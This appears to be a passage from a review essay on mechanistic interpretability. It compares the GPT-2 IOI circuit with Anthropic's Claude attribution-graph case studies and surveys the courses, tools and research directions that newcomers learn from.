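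Another part of the benchmark tests how well a method locates a concept the researcher already has in mind. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better at this than ordinary neurons, and a method trained on labelled examples did best. This result is a reason for caution about methods that depend on learned features. It does not directly test attribution graphs, because those graphs use transcoders and are mainly meant to reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

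Other researchers have since entered their own methods in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods was particularly effective for finding circuits, as was filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. A circuit found once, with one method, may therefore include components that a second attempt would not find.

The benchmark cannot include the Claude cases because the model is closed. It could include the method, since *circuit-tracer* already produces attribution graphs for Gemma-2 2B. But an attribution graph consists of features and covers a single prompt, while the benchmark's circuits usually consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers and cover a task. Someone would first have to combine many graphs and convert them into circuits of that kind.

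Mueller and colleagues also favour a different kind of intervention, which sets a component to the value it takes on another real input and so keeps it within its normal range. The Texas swap follows the same idea but uses negative and greatly strengthened activations, which the model may never produce on its own.

### One checklist for five results

The table applies the same checks to IOI and the four Claude cases. "Refusal" covers both the bleach request and the questions about names.

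| Check | IOI | Dallas | Rhyme | Addition | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered | 100,000 sentences from 15 templates | One, with five swaps | One couplet, with injections into 25 poems | One sum, with features plotted for 10,000 | A few, with shared features ranked over 200 |
| Score for the named circuit | 87% | None | None | None | None |
| Interventions in the original model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
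| Specific predictions | Repeating the other name causes errors: correct | Five new capitals: correct | New last word: correct in 70% of trials | New last digit in a citation: correct | Mostly correct, but "unknown name" failed |
| Comparison that could expose a general disturbance | Repeating the same name instead | Different places give different capitals | Other token positions | Each route can change without the other | Known and unknown names, but at very high strengths |
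| Main rival or gap | Heads missing from the circuit | Memorised shortcut of unknown size | No planned word found in half the poems | Hidden carry step | Wrong label for "unknown name" |
| Outsiders can test the same model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Evidence from open models | Studied in one | Reproduced | Mostly not reproduced | Similar rules | Similar features for known and unknown names |
| Task in the benchmark | Yes | No | No | Yes, with other models | No |

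Of the four Claude cases, Dallas has the strongest support because its predictions were the most specific and other groups could repeat the main experiment on open models. Addition has the best coverage, but the predictions for most of its interventions covered only which route would weaken, not what the new answer would be. The rhyme result depends most on trusting Anthropic, because outsiders can't test Haiku or find the whole mechanism in a model they can test.

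## Which circuits newcomers now learn from

Four of six current courses and tutorials still use the induction head as the main circuit for beginners, and two of those four go on to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. The Claude 3.5 Haiku circuits come first only in a software tutorial and a class presentation. The sample is small, and its six items are not independent because one of the courses repackages another.

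### What learners redo

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a free curriculum by Callum McDougall that also runs as a bootcamp of four to five weeks. When its chapter on transformers had eight exercise sets, an overview listed only the first two as compulsory. In these, students built a transformer and then located induction heads in a two-layer model. Finding the IOI circuit was an optional set, recommended for people who like experiments. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counted twelve sets in August 2026, with induction heads still in the second and IOI still in its own. None of the set titles mentions Claude or attribution graphs, though the set on sparse-autoencoder circuits includes some work with transcoders.

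An independent guide spreads this material over twelve weeks. Learners identify induction heads in week 3, in arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*. IOI follows in week 5, in arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, and here part of it is required:

1. Learners run GPT-2 small on the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink and on a corrupted copy in which Mary gives the drink.
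2. They patch one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run.
3. They calculate how much of the clean result this restores:

recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Here m is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". With invented values of 3 for the clean run, −3 for the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Repeating the calculation for every layer and position gives a heatmap. Recovery is high at the repeated name in the early layers and at the last token from around layer 7.

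Another plot on the same page shows how the preference for the right name changes across layers. The attention heads in layer 9 add almost all of it, and layers 10 and 11 then reduce it. This fits the original account, which places two of the three name movers in layer 9 and the negative name movers in layers 10 and 11.

The required work ends with activation patching. Path patching, a full replication and attribution graphs are optional. So a learner can finish the week having redone one experiment from the IOI study, without tracing the links between heads or testing a whole circuit for faithfulness.

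Induction heads also have a chapter in an online textbook. *Induction Heads* (Tsugrii, 2025) presents them as "a complete case study", in which readers find the heads, plot their attention, remove them and measure the effect. The textbook's *Exercises* use GPT-2 small. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, has a teaching chapter on induction heads too. In its monthly series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, learners work out how a tiny network does a task such as finding the largest number in a list.

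The main tutorial for *circuit-tracer*, the library by Hanna and colleagues, takes users through two findings from the Claude case studies, using Gemma-2 2B. In slides from a university in Charlotte, North Carolina, Conor Miller-Lynch presented the *Circuit Tracing* paper by Ameisen and colleagues. The main example was the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and 36 + 59 was in the backup slides. This shows which case a presenter with limited time found easiest to explain, but one presentation is little evidence of what universities teach.

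| Material | Main or first circuit | What learners redo |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Induction heads | Induction heads, and IOI if they choose it |
| arena-in-12-weeks | Induction heads | Induction heads and one part of IOI |
| Tsugrii's textbook | Induction heads | Induction heads |
| Bau Lab | Induction heads | Toy algorithms, in the puzzles |
| *circuit-tracer* tutorial | A Claude case | Two Claude findings, in Gemma-2 2B |
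| Charlotte presentation | Michael Jordan's sport | Nothing |

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends that beginners work with both older exercises and newer attribution graphs. He considers ARENA's introduction essential and recommends the IOI set for learning activation patching. After at most a month, he advises moving on to projects of one to five days. He suggests, for example, forming a hypothesis from an attribution graph of Gemma and then checking it by other means, such as changing the prompt. He advises beginners against training CLTs because it takes too much computing power.

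### Tools for making graphs

Learners can make attribution graphs because *circuit-tracer* is open source. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes its release on 29 May 2025, two months after the Claude papers. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library as Anthropic Fellows. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, where anyone can type in a prompt and get a graph without writing code.

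Earlier software for finding feature circuits required a dataset and a measure of performance, while *circuit-tracer* requires only a prompt. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. Small models run on Google Colab, which provides free processors. The convenience has a drawback for teaching, because choosing the sentences and the measure is a large part of what students practise in the IOI exercise, and *circuit-tracer* produces a graph even if the user hasn't decided what behaviour it should explain.

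At first, users had to write code to intervene on a feature. By August 2025 they could do it on Neuronpedia, as Lin (2025) explained in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The same post introduced "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", a two-part video course hosted by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Lindsey and colleagues reported that month that Neuronpedia users had generated over 7,000 graphs, though many of these may be quick trials that nobody annotated or tested.

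Later libraries include CLT-Forge, which lets academic groups train the transcoders, and graph software from EleutherAI, a research group. *circuit-tracer* now works with more models too. Version 0.5.0, which another developer published from a copy of the code by Hanna and colleagues, supports OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, among others. A student with enough computing power could therefore look for planned rhymes in Gemma-3-27B, although support for Gemma 3 is experimental and slow.

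AI agents may change how students redo examples. The projects that Lin and colleagues collected in April 2026 include a tool by Zach Goldfine, who was then learning from ARENA. Its user asks a coding agent to replicate an interpretability paper on a different open model and submit the results. This could produce many more replications, but according to Kuhn, students learn from an exemplar by working through it, and here the agent does most of that work.

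### Dallas as the standard demonstration

When Neuronpedia added interventions, Lin demonstrated them on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" or "Texas" group, or adding a feature for California, changed the answer much as similar interventions had in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can now repeat these experiments in a browser.

The prompt has since become a common way to introduce a new method. Neuronpedia used it again in 2026 to show graphs with attention nodes, Arora and colleagues used it for circuits of neurons in Llama, and Franco and colleagues used it to trace attention in Gemma. It suits this purpose because it is short, its answer is one word, and the missing step is common knowledge. Swapping the state also gives a new answer that is easy to check.

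Those qualities make Dallas a good first exercise but a poor test of a tool. Someone who expects to find a "Texas" group may accept a loose collection of features under that label. Attribution graphs are mainly used to find answers nobody knows in advance, and the Dallas example cannot show how the tool performs in those cases.

Newcomers also learn from examples other than Dallas. The *circuit-tracer* documentation has code for the prompt "The capital of France is" and for prompts about an invented acronym and Michael Jordan's sport. The paper about the library opens with a graph for "The keys on the cabinet", a classic test of whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

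### From text to images

In 2026 researchers extended attribution graphs to models that read or produce images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of Gemma-3-4B, which accepts pictures as well as text. Labelling features was harder than in a text model because a picture enters the language model as 256 tokens that correspond to no words, so they traced attention back through the image encoder to make a heat map of the image regions that contributed to each token. Their cases include mathematics in pictures, an error about a hand with six fingers, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle.

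Yang and colleagues intervened in Gemma's replacement model, while the Claude studies intervened in the original model. Yang and colleagues' results confirm that the replacement model behaves as its graph predicts, but Gemma itself might respond differently.

*DifFRACT* covers image generation with the diffusion model FLUX.1. Because the MLP layers receive different inputs at each denoising step, the transcoders also take the step number as input. Each graph explains only one feature at one step and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end processor.

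Selection and testing were in some ways stricter than in the Claude studies. The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked. For ten experiments, annotators compared pictures without knowing which came from an intervention, a precaution Lindsey and colleagues had not taken.

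One experiment tried to correct the model's habit of giving an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. The graph therefore provided information that a simpler search for features did not.

### GPT-2 as a test bed

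People who build transcoders still try many of their ideas on GPT-2. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues used it to compare transcoder designs. One was the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from an MLP layer's input to its estimated output, alongside the sparse features. Adding this path reduced reconstruction error but generally lowered the replacement score. They suspect the path passes on errors from earlier layers.

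In a small Llama model, however, skip transcoders seemed to have some advantage over ordinary per-layer transcoders. Experiments on GPT-2 take little compute, but a design that does badly in GPT-2 may do better in a newer model.

A graph can be small because few features are active before pruning or because pruning removes most of them. In the GPT-2 tests, combining the two approaches worked better than relying entirely on either. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that transcoders should have about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph needs, with pruning removing the rest.

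Draye and colleagues checked CLT-Forge on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their example graph shows GPT-2 completing 'The opposite of "large" is', which is similar to the prompt about "small" in the Claude studies. The graph has a replacement score of 0.77. They say few studies have applied CLTs so far and cite two, including Goodfire's greater-than replication, which also used GPT-2.

Researchers have also studied the IOI task in models other than GPT-2. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch on a version of the task that uses symbols instead of English. One layer with two attention heads was enough to solve it. The symbolic task is easier, so the comparison with GPT-2's 26 heads is not exact. Still, it suggests that much of the circuit students learn about comes from GPT-2's training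 on ordinary text rather than from what the task requires.

### Later graphs at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers kept using attribution graphs on Haiku after the first papers. For the August 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Isaac Kauvar told the model "You are a preschool student" and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it correctly answered 3√3.

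The graph suggests the following route:

1. "Preschool student" activates features for children of preschool age, although the prompt mentions neither an age nor a child.
2. These activate features for role-playing as a child.
3. The role-playing features strengthen "I don't know".

A feature for hard problems also contributes to the refusal. It is inactive when Haiku, playing a preschooler, is asked about the square root of 25, which it does answer. Strengthening the feature on that question made a refusal more likely. Haiku declined the question about the invented athlete because it lacked the answer, but when it refused as a preschooler, it had the answer and the role suppressed it. Kauvar's study covers one prompt, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

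Anthropic's 2026 study of the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 used verbal descriptions of activations rather than a CLT. One study with a different method does not show that Anthropic has stopped making attribution graphs of its newer models.

### Three views of what to teach next

Of Kuhn's three tests, the Claude cases are furthest from passing the test of agreement. Anthropic's own researchers called the field "pre-paradigmatic" in 2025, and researchers disagree about which kind of work newcomers should imitate.

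#### From microscopes to biology

In their part of the joint review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that the field has put much of its effort into developing better methods. They think the existing methods, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions, and that more researchers should now use them. They compare an attribution graph to the cataloguing of finch beaks that helped inspire the theory of evolution, since both can suggest new hypotheses that other experiments then have to test.

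On this view, the Claude cases are good examples because they start with a puzzling behaviour and end with a mechanism. Students, however, have to work with smaller models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen concede in the same review that the behaviours found in these models are often less "exciting" than Haiku's. They also report that error nodes often block the path to the important part of a circuit.

#### Different examples for different skills

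The week 5 lesson of arena-in-12-weeks treats the methods as steps in one investigation, which would mean that neither set of examples replaces the other. An attribution graph suggests a computation "worth testing", and the next step is to check the graph's errors and intervene on its features.

The two kinds of exercise train different habits. In the IOI assignment, learners have to fix the prompts, the measure and the baseline before they change anything. With a graph, they have to read many examples of a feature, name it and decide which features belong together. Students who know only IOI may have no idea where to start on an unfamiliar behaviour, and those who have worked only with graphs may believe the first plausible explanation.

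The drawback is the time required. All the material on attribution graphs in this course is optional, so a student who does only the required work covers only the older half of the material.

#### Practical methods, or networks built to be understood

Nanda has also argued that circuits should no longer be the main goal, and that finding another one is no longer enough. Nanda thinks papers in the style of the IOI study seldom made further progress after listing a circuit's parts, because heads and layers have no single clear meaning. By December 2025 Nanda was recommending a much more pragmatic approach that judges methods by whether they help with a real problem and compares them with simpler alternatives.

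Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about becoming "a big convert to probes", the kind of simple classifier that Ma and Rui trained. Nanda also co-wrote the microscope argument and still regards attribution graphs as a promising tool, so this is less of a break with that argument than it may seem. But Nanda thinks that fully reverse engineering a model is close to hopeless. There seems to be a long tail of minor rules behind the structure that people can understand. Anyone who wants guarantees about the model's behaviour has to account for these rules, though practical users can mostly ignore them.

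OpenAI has tried changing the network instead of the method. Its researchers trained a weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are zero, on Python code. If few connections remain, a person may be able to follow them without a transcoder. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues published a viewer for the model's MLP neurons and warned that the work was not yet fully validated.

Even with sparse connections, some neurons still have more than one meaning. For example, one neuron in the viewer is most negative on Python's "sorted" function and most positive on the keyword "for". It is also unclear how much a student would learn from such a network about Claude, which was not trained this way.

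Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are using the same model to study single weights. They set a weight to zero, find the texts on which the model's predictions change most, and examine what the two parts connected by that weight respond to. They want to understand each weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters. Olah and colleagues proposed a similar test in 2020, which was to predict the effect of editing a circuit's weights.
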